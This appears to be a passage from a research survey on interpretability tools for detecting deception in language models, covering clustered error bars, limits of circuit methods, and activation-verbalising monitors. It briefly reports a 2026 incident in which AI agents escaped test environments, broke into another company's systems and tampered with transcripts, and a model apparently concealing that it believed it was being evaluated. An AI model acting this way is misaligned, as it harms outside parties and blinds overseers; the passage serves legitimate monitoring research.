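Tokens from the same episode share a topic, a user and a set of instructions, so their scores tend to be similar. A study that treats them as independent will overstate its precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The standard error, which measures how much a result would vary between samples, needs an extra term for the pairs within each group:

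$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}$$

Here $e_{i,c}$ is the score of item $i$ in group $c$ minus the overall average, $n$ is the total number of items, and the second sum counts each pair in a group once. If every group has $m$ items and any two items in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the extra term is about $(m-1)\rho$ times the first. Statisticians call the resulting factor the design effect:

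$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

If 100 episodes have 1,000 tokens each and the correlation within an episode is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9. The 100,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 990 independent ones. If a probe classifies 80% of the tokens correctly, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, while the correct one is about 1.3.

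Lengthening each episode to 2,000 tokens raises the effective number only from 991 to 996, and no episode length can raise it above 1,000. Doubling the number of episodes would double the effective number. The formula assumes that distant tokens are as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones. If the correlation fades with distance, long episodes contain more information than the formula implies.

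Miller advises researchers to compute clustered standard errors whenever items come in related groups, and to report the number of groups beside the number of items. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were almost the same (0.51 and 0.46), so the effect of clustering has to be measured each time. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations for language model evaluations.

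The same advice applies to repeated samples. If a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages. For instance, the 20 traces in which Bogdan and colleagues measured sentence importance contain almost 2,900 sentences but come from only ten problems. Miller also recommends comparing two models by their differences on each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. Researchers could compare two pooling rules the same way, by their differences on each episode.

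### Why circuits don't yet explain an episode

Researchers can pool the scores of a probe, but circuit methods are harder to extend because they need a measure of the output that changes when researchers patch a component. For the indirect object task, the measure is the difference between the logits of two names at one position. Deception has no such pair of tokens, since a model can tell the same lie in many ways.

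One option is to keep the text of a response fixed and measure the probability of all of it. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the response, then

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This works technically, but most of the terms concern ordinary wording and grammar. A circuit found this way might mainly explain how the model writes fluent sentences. Researchers could keep only the tokens that make the response false, but then they would have to decide which tokens those are.

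Researchers can also patch a component, let the model write a new response and judge whether that response is deceptive. But once one token differs, the new text no longer lines up with the original. Sampling a token is also a discrete choice, so the usual gradient shortcuts for estimating many effects at once don't apply. Even for GPT-2 small, testing all 144 attention heads with 100 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each would require generating 14.4 million tokens for a single prompt.

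Averaging over examples can also hide differences between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the standard methods return one circuit per dataset and never check whether the model handles all the examples in the same way. Deception is a varied category, and no single set of instructions gave a good probe for every test, so a single mechanism seems unlikely.

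Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems, and wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

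*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) applies this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and as far as Henry could tell from the reports, nobody examined the model's activations. The evaluator METR found that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Explanations of this episode therefore rest mostly on what the agents wrote, including transcripts they had tampered with.

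### Putting activations into words

Anthropic has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey argues that if a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, it becomes more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect its activations directly.

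*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words. It resembles an SAE, but uses a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector $h$ into text, and another turns the text back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible.

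This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people, so a description might help the second copy rebuild the vector without meaning what a human reader thinks it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which is important because people find a fluent sentence more persuasive than a number.

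Each such description covers a single activation vector, although it may read like a claim about the whole episode. A transcript of 1,000 tokens can have 1,000 descriptions for each layer, so researchers need a pooling rule here too. An auditor who looks for one suspicious description is in effect using the maximum, while one who summarises them all is doing something closer to averaging. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, an auditor who read 200 descriptions per transcript would find at least one false mention in 87% of transcripts.

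Pooling can also be part of the tool. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. They built it by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the activations and averaging this over many token positions. Anthropic later reported that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. An improved version first sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

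Some tools start from a larger unit, such as the turn-level SAE described earlier, which averages the activations of a whole message before looking for features. If 32 features are active at a time, a 500-token message has 32 active features instead of 16,000. Anthropic found that the SAE's advantage persisted in turns 150 times longer than the average turn in its training data. This is consistent with the failure of the mean on long prompts to Gemini, because an average preserves what is true of a whole message, such as its topic, but a one-sentence lie in a long message would barely change it.
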